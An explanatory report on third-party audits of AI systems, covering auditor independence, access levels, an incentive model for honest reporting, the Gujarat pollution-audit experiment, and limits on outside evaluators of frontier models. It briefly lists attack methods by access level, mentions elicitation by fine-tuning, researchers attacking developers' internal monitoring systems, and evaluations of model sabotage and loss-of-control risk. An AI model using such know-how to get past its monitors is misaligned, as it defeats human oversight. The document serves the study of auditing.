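# Third-Party AI Audits: Independence, Access and Accountability

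## What a third-party AI audit is

A third-party AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria by people independent of that company. The company is called the auditee. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, systems that choose what people see online, facial recognition products and, more recently, the general-purpose language models behind chatbots. Some audits are compulsory, such as the bias audits of automated hiring tools that New York City has required since July 2023. Many are voluntary. People use the word "audit" both for a journalist's tests of a public website and for a paid engagement with access to company files.

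### One audit, from question to finding

Economists have long tested human employers for racial discrimination by sending out pairs of fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies this method to fourteen language models to test whether they treat Black and white applicants alike when screening applications.

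The researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings from the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers gave each model a posting and a single candidate, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

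The measure is a subtraction: the share of white-named candidates who get a "yes", minus the share of Black-named candidates who do. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the result rests on the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could produce such a split, the researchers used McNemar's test, which needs only the two counts, *b* and *c*:

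χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the model had no bias either way, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in twenty. A value of 186 practically rules out chance. The gap is somewhat wider than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms.

The other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, gave a different picture. None significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. (Two of the nine drop out under a stricter correction for testing many models at once.)

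That published finding is fairly clear, but it holds for one way of asking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for ratings and rankings as well as yes-or-no decisions. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, the one model in both studies, favored Black names by about a point, but Vohra and Ravikiran pooled their five models, so a one-point lean in one of them would move the pooled figure by only a fifth of a point. They also found that the test itself affected the rankings, since candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race that they measured.

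### Who counts as a third party

Gao and colleagues work in a university finance department and accessed the models through commercial services. People disagree about whether this makes their study a third-party audit.

It is generally agreed that in a first-party audit a company examines its own product, as when the maker of a screening tool has its own staff run the paired test. Disagreement begins with the second party. ISO, the international standards body, defines second parties as customers and others with an interest in the auditee. Its draft guidance on auditing (ISO, 2025) gives the example of organizations that audit their own suppliers. An employer that tests screening software before buying it would also fit. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces ISO wording that defines third parties as independent auditing organizations, such as certifiers, or government agencies.

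*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps close to this convention. Its examples of third-party audits include one that the auditee itself arranged, in which Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, instead classes anyone under contract to the developer as a second party, including the big accounting firms, and reserves "third party" for those with no such contract. Under that definition, the Myanmar assessment would be a second-party audit.

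Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) take a middle position in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays but rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. These might include a ban on selling the auditee other services, or legal liability for false assurance. Without such safeguards, they class an outside contractor's work as internal. All of them are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs audits, so the position suits their business, but it also matches how financial auditing works.

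The same writers also disagree about unpaid outsiders, but with their positions reversed. *Addressing the regulatory gap* counts researchers and civil society groups as third parties and describes them as vital. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that, by convention, it is oversight rather than an audit. Lam and colleagues agree, because they define an audit as requiring formal access to the system. By that definition, the paired-résumé study is not an audit. This seems too strict. A study with a clear question, a fixed method and a published result does much of what people want from an audit, and its lack of access is better treated as a limit on what it can find than as a reason to call it something else.

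A contract between auditor and vendor also reveals less about the auditor's independence than these definitions suggest. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, compares two audits of hiring software, both done with the vendor's cooperation. HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to check its video-interview assessments. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first, and the report included no account of how much the company had influenced the wording. The vendor pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred the company from editing or suppressing findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to the apparent conflict of interest. Both audits are second-party work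 under the stricter definition, yet readers have much better grounds to trust the pymetrics audit. Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree, and asks who controls which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask and what becomes public.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. The 24,024 pairs of applications are an evaluation in this sense. They yield a number, but nobody can judge whether it is good or bad until someone decides what result would have been acceptable.

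An audit includes both a standard and a verdict. Raji and colleagues describe it as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly stated expectations. Lam and colleagues also call for public criteria, precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each, and an outcome such as pass or fail. Gao and colleagues set no numerical pass mark, though they write that systematic favor toward either group fails a basic requirement of equal treatment. The same answers can look different under a different measure. Under New York City's law, auditors report an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group instead of subtracting one from the other.

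An audit can also cover things that testing the model cannot reveal. The checklist in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes the origin and quality of the training data, how the company monitors and fixes problems, and whether someone with real authority who had no part in building the system reviewed it.

Verification means checking a claim that someone else has made. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the auditee runs them and the auditor examines the evidence. With a screening tool, the vendor would run the paired test and hand over its records, and the auditor would check how the vendor chose the sample, who did the work and whether the records support the figures. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly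 because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run their own tests may be too close to them to judge them well, but they acknowledge that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification also limits the auditor to the tests the auditee chose, unless the criteria require others. If the vendor tested for racial bias but not age bias, a careful auditor could confirm the results and still miss age bias.

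These distinctions help in reading what AI developers write about outside scrutiny, since developers tend to use different terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes "third-party assessments" as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents these assessments as additional evidence for claims. Both descriptions are closer to evaluation and verification than to an audit of the company, because the claims being examined set the scope.

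### What accountability requires

Even if an auditor finds a gap, the developer has not necessarily been held to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The later survey *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes this sequence as the usual one in the field.

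Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of consequences for the actor. The forum need not punish anyone, and the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but without that possibility the actor is only providing information. He is equally firm that transparency is not accountability. Open records may give a forum what it needs, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to scrutinize them.

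The résumé study lacks most of the relationship this definition describes. Gao and colleagues produced information about a model's behavior, but their study did not oblige OpenAI to explain the 2.12-point gap, give anyone the right to question the company about it, or impose a penalty.

In Bovens's chain, a private AI auditor's opinion is information that somebody with power may or may not use, even though it is a judgement in the ordinary sense. Bovens does list audit offices among his examples of forums, and a national audit office may question officials and publish a damning judgement. But he adds that such offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. A private auditor of an AI company is weaker still, because it has no right to answers beyond what a contract or statute provides.

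A lawsuit includes the whole chain of accountability, since the company has to answer, the court can question and judge it, and the outcome can cost it money. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit could serve as evidence in such a case, but it could not replace the court. A company may also use an audit in ways the auditor did not intend. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organization's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected people's faces.

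### What is inside a model

How good the information is depends on what the auditor may look at, and the options make sense only with some vocabulary.

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and the models in Gao and colleagues' panel have from 8 billion to 397 billion of them. Developers set the weights by running the model on a vast collection of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to improve the model's predictions.

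A toy model makes the other terms concrete. Let it read two numbers about an applicant: *x*, years of experience, and *n*, which is 1 if the name belongs to a certain group and 0 if not. It calculates

*h* = 0.5*x* − 0.3*n*, and then the score *s* = 2*h*

The weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 2. For an applicant with four years of experience and *n* = 1, *h* is 1.7 and the score is 3.4. The intermediate value *h* is an activation, which changes with each input, while the weights stay the same. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. Here the gradient of the score with respect to *n* is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so belonging to the group lowers an applicant's score by 0.6 points. Developers use gradients with respect to weights to decide which way to adjust each weight during training. An auditor can use gradients with respect to the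 input to find which parts of an application affect the decision.

Someone who could not see inside the toy model could still switch *n* from 1 to 0 and see the score rise from 3.4 to 4.0. Testing from outside can reveal everything about this model because it is linear and has only two inputs. A real model has no weight labeled "name", its gradients vary from one input to the next, and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

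Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as one employer's past hiring decisions. Auditors can also use it to test a model, since a little extra training can bring out abilities that the model does not ordinarily display.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to a system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. This is also called input-output testing, and it is what Gao and colleagues did. Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities behind an answer. In the hiring test, these would distinguish a "yes" at 51% from a "yes" at 95%, which look identical with black-box access. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations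 and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. A variant, de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights.

Outside-the-box access covers the model's history and use: training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results, and deployment details. It is a separate kind of access, not a higher level of access to the model. An auditor who has every document but no connection to the model cannot test it on even one résumé, as the last column of the table shows.

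| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets; hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated attacks that need only queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks that use output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks that use gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study or manipulation of activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
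| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of data, code and development methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The table follows Casper and colleagues but merges some of their rows. "Attacks" are searches for inputs that make a model fail. The grey-box column assumes the common case in which the auditor sees output probabilities; other kinds of grey-box access permit other tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because finding no problems through queries alone is different from finding none after searching the model's internals. A similar concern underlies AI Assurance Levels, a proposed four-step scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

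### Three conditions

An audit can help hold a developer to account only if the auditor is free to report what it finds, has enough access to find it, and is heard by someone who can act. The first two conditions tend to conflict. Journalists and academics with no ties to a company can publish what they like, but, as Bogen observes, they struggle to get inside information and usually start work after a system's release, when the harm may already have happened. An auditor under contract to the company gets more access but has a reason to keep its client happy.

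The third condition lies mostly outside the auditor's control. Bogen describes a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice in which Meta agreed to have an outside reviewer check its quarterly compliance reports against negotiated measures. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could reject that choice and ask the court to pick someone else. The agreement listed the information Meta had to hand over, and disputes went to the court.

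## Why independence changes what auditors report

A client that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor next year. A few quantities determine how much that threat distorts the report, and a small model can combine them.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and must choose between reporting it and handing over a clean report. If the auditor reports the fault, the client drops the auditor with probability *q*, and future fees worth *F* go with it. If the auditor hides the fault, someone exposes the false report with probability *p*, at a cost to the auditor of *L* in fines, damages and lost reputation. On average honesty costs *qF* and lying costs *pL*, so self-interest favors honesty only when

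*pL* > *qF*

Suppose an auditor expects another $500,000 in fees from a client and thinks an unfavorable report has a 60% chance of losing that client. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If exposure would cost $5 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, lying costs $100,000 on average, so the auditor comes out $200,000 ahead by lying. Honesty would become more profitable with any one of these changes: a chance of exposure above 6%, a penalty above $15 million, a chance of losing the client below 20%, or fees at stake below about $167,000.

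The model needs one addition. An auditor who has already decided on a clean report can skip the work, which saves a further sum *c*, so the condition is really *pL* > *qF* + *c*. (For the auditor above, *c* is zero because the work is already done.)

A psychological objection to this approach is that auditors don't weigh their incentives this way. Research by Max Bazerman and others suggests that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If that is the main problem, changing auditors' incentives might do little.

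### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator.

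The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices many auditors cannot have taken all the readings, and skipping them saved the auditors *c*.

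The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system made four changes, each to a different part of the model.

| Change | What the researchers did | Term altered |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Drew an auditor for each plant, which the plant had to use | *q* falls toward zero, because the plant cannot dismiss the auditor |
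| Central payment | Paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool | *F* no longer depends on pleasing the plant, and the fee covers *c* |
| Re-checks | Sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of readings | *p* rises |
| Accuracy pay (second year only) | Paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter | *L* rises by up to 17,500 rupees per audit |

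Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and placed 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges' engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings were false passes.

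The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, while the engineers found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so each firm's reports under the two systems can be compared. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Better auditors moving to the better-paid work therefore cannot explain the result. The comparison also partly answers the psychological objection, because whatever mix of calculation and unconscious bias produced the false reports, most of it disappeared when the incentives changed.

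Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the cut at 28%. This is the less certain of the two results, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues offer a convincing reason, which is that these plants had more to fear from honest reports. The regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but these measures made up more than 70% of its actions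 against plants at over ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show the effect of each one alone. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize that timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant can offset higher pay with a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Anyone who borrows only one part of the Gujarat scheme for AI audits should therefore not expect the same 80% effect.

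A post on the blog gulzar05 (2015) questions whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn this, and calls the old system a disingenuous baseline because it was so bad. The complaint about the baseline has some force. Where a report sells for less than the measurements cost, there is a lot of false reporting to remove, and a cleaner market would have less to gain. But it was ordinary for the audited party to hire its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked otherwise, though the blog offers a counterexample in small public works, such as school buildings, in some Indian states.

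Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reforms in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation. Software now assigns auditors without input from them or officials, and industry pays a fixed fee. Rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extend random assignment to the whole country but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by the "project proponent", meaning the auditee, among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might fade, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

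### Enron, the audit regulator and credit ratings

In February 2001, partners at Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, met to discuss their client Enron, an energy company. They talked about the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership while working there. According to Fox News (2015), they also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They judged that they could manage the risk, and Andersen kept Enron as a client.

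Those are real numbers for *F* in the model. Andersen's recent experience of *L* was a $110 million settlement over its audits of the appliance maker Sunbeam, about one year of the fees it hoped to earn from Enron. An enormous *L* does not deter an auditor who thinks *p* is close to zero, and this time *L* was the whole firm. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen over its handling of the audit. Andersen gave up its licenses, and rivals bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then Andersen's reputation was too damaged for it to return as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

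Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It set up a regulator for the auditors of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit, inspects their work and can fine them. That raised *p* and *L*. The act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, which reduced *F*. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favor of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not include that requirement. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so *q* changed little.

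Investors seem to have thought the new oversight worked. It reached different companies at different times, which let Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compare them in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the regime. People put more weight on numbers they trust, so this is evidence about credibility, but only indirect evidence about whether the audits improved.

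The PCAOB's own inspections measure the audits more directly, and the results are less flattering. In both 2022 and 2023, two decades after the reform, inspectors found that in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts the last figure in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The earlier trend pointed to 14% or 17%, and the SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer admits that any explanation is speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process secret. His suspicion still exposes a weakness in any system that relies on *p*, because outsiders who see only the number of bad audits can't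 tell whether it fell because auditors improved or because inspectors became more lenient.

Credit ratings come closest to a test of *F* on its own. Most bond issuers pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to take payment up front, so an issuer could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a poor rating, though it could still take its next bond to another agency.

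### The remedies and what they cost

Developers of AI models mostly choose their own outside testers, so proposals for AI start from much the same place as Gujarat did.

Having a regulator assign auditors changes *q* directly. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends this for the voluntary carbon market, with random selection from a qualified pool. Such a pool would be harder to assemble for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all doing standard measurements, but few organizations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a random draw could easily pick the wrong one. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, who compared audit systems in nine industries in *Public vs Private Bodies*, also describe public tendering as inflexible. Assignment also makes the auditor dependent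 on the regulator instead of the client, which is an improvement only if the regulator wants to hear bad news.

Pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, does little by itself if developers can still pick their auditors, because they will pick lenient ones. Someone also has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip the work, as they did under the old Gujarat system when they reported readings they hadn't taken. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would supply a large share of the money. If contributions were voluntary, the people running the fund would worry about losing a contributor much as an auditor worries about losing a client, so contributions probably have to be compulsory.

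Rotation limits *F*, since an auditor in the last year of a fixed term has nothing more to earn from that client. But Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common, presumably because lenient auditors could win work from other plants. Each rotation also discards what the auditor has learned about the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's internal systems are surely no easier to learn.

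Auditors may hope for a job with the company they audit, as well as future fees. Cooling-off periods bar people from moving between auditor and auditee for a set time, and the Big Four inspections suggest that regulators need them too. Kramer points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from Ernst & Young, whose rate of deficient audits fell furthest of the four, from 28% to 5% in a year. He asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about their old firm. In AI, cooling-off periods would make skilled auditors harder to recruit, because the people best able to examine a frontier model are often the people developers want to hire, and a ban on moving makes auditing a less attractive career.

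Disclosure of financial ties is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. It doesn't change *q* or *F*, and it can raise *p* only if readers respond by checking audits more closely. In Gujarat, everyone knew who paid the auditors. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, so the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. Honest auditors gained nothing, because their reports were treated the same way.

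Liability raises *L*, but the auditor's expected loss is only *L* multiplied by *p*. In the worked example, with a one-in-fifty chance of exposure, the penalty had to exceed $15 million. A small non-profit with $2 million in the bank cannot lose $15 million, so it would have to buy insurance and charge more, or leave the field. Those that stayed might hedge their opinions until they were useless. A penalty that destroys an auditor also shrinks the market. Four firms now audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, so a regulator may hesitate to put another out of business, and AI has fewer qualified auditors to spare.

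### Pollution has a meter

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could return to the same pipe a few days later, take another sample and compare both readings with a legal limit. Financial auditors cannot directly measure a company's health, but they have settled accounting standards, and PCAOB inspectors can judge whether an audit firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion without working out the true accounts. AI auditors have neither a direct measure of risk, such as the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, nor a settled standard for how much testing is enough. Even for racial bias in hiring, which is easy to count, the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran got different results. An auditor whose finding fails a re-check can always reply that the second team asked a different question.

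So *p* has to be the chance that someone can *prove* a report wrong, and for AI that may be close to zero even when the report is bad. Increasing liability then achieves little, and reducing *q* and *F* matters more. But if both *q* and *p* are zero, the auditor gains nothing by lying or by working hard, and saves *c* by doing less. Independence therefore removes the auditor's reason to please the client without adding a reason to investigate thoroughly.

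Carbon offsets are a closer parallel to AI than factory chimneys are. The value of an offset depends on how much carbon would have reached the air without the project, which nobody can observe. In July 2025 Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argued in *Science* that auditors whom the companies choose and pay cannot vouch for the projects they assess. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that the two researchers blame unconscious bias as well as money. Their research pointed to 95 certified projects that were later rejected or suspended. Verra, the registry that had certified them, replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked those 95 out of 2,485 because they already knew the projects overstated their credits. Verra is right that a hand-picked sample gives no failure rate. The researchers answered, in a response reddmonitor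 published in *Caveat emptor*, that Verra had not disputed the conflict of interest, and they are right too. The researchers who studied Gujarat could put the share of false passes at 29%, but the two sides in the offset dispute cannot agree on whether the failures are typical.

A second auditor can check some parts of an AI audit much as one would check a meter reading, including whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its security controls keep intruders out, and whether a fixed set of inputs gives the reported result. The Gujarat scheme could transfer fairly well to these jobs. Stein and colleagues propose a similar division of work. Private auditors under public oversight would review governance and security and run tests that need only queries, while public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need inside access. Their study describes how industries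 arrange audits but does not measure which arrangements work, so this is more a reasoned proposal than a finding. It does fit the model, since a public body has no client to lose. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for the public bodies' share of the work.

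## How independent outside testers of AI are

Four kinds of examiner test the most capable AI models. Frontier developers use their own staff. Specialist organizations test by agreement with the developer, sometimes for a fee. The British and American governments run testing institutes. Everyone else, including most academics and journalists, tests without an invitation, usually through an ordinary account. Unlike the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, these examiners are not assigned at random or paid from a common pool, so most of them have something to lose by reporting bad news.

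| Examiner | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who can delay or edit publication | What a critical report puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The developer | The developer | The developer | Careers and launch dates |
| Evaluator working by agreement | The evaluator, within the access the developer grants | Donors or the developer | Often the developer, at least for non-public information | Future access, and any fees |
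| Government institute | The institute, for models the developer agrees to share | Taxpayers | The government, which may also protect company secrets | Voluntary access and political support |
| Uninvited tester | The tester | A university, a newsroom, a grant or the tester | Nobody in advance, though the developer can threaten to sue | The account, and possibly a lawsuit |

### Evaluators who work by agreement

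METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but companies do give it a lot of free use of their models. METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Developers can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but they can still deny it access to a model. Of the fifteen evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. In the model of the auditor's incentives, the *F* at stake for METR is future access.

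Outside testers may have to accept limits on what they publish in exchange for access to a model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. In return, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had reported the same approval requirement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

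METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts from an earlier review of this kind, apparently of the GPT-5 report. They included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

A developer's veto can weaken a report even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell whether it was used. Suppose testers would reach a worrying conclusion about one model in five. If they can always publish it, a reassuring report means they were reassured. If the developer blocks half of the worrying conclusions, 90 out of 100 reports will look reassuring, but the testers will have been worried in 10 of those 90. A reader who sees a reassuring report should then put the chance that the testers were worried at 11%. If the developer blocks every worrying conclusion,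 that chance is 20%, the same as before the report was published. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions is therefore valuable, but it appeared in a post that OpenAI had to approve.

METR has since shown that better terms are possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymize their own non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

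Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR takes no fees, but it reports that its wish to stay on good terms with companies influenced its judgment. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", though an editor might have cut those anyway.

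METR's need for developers' trust also limits what its staff may say in conversation. Under confidentiality rules that METR (2026) published in February, staff should not comment on developers using non-public information. They should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the outsiders who know most about frontier companies are also among the least free to discuss them.

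Anthropic has let METR criticize it in some detail. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, then published its own assessment of whether the redactions were justified. In May 2026, METR published two versions of a critical review of another Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences between the versions (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore check whether anything important changed, which is much better than having to take it on trust.

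Some evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay from the parties it works for, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work whose payment depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular answer, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Apollo Research argues that a healthy field has to pay its evaluators properly. The argument has some merit, since few organizations can count on raising $71 million from donors.

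Developers also control how long an evaluator can work. METR's four-company pilot allowed one month for the assessment. In two other exercises that METR lists in its updates, outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then of OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for pre-launch safety tests that had previously taken months.

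### Government institutes

Government institutes in Britain and the United States don't depend on AI developers for money, but they still need developers' consent to test their models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute already gets access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The arrangement is voluntary, though the minister did not rule out legislation.

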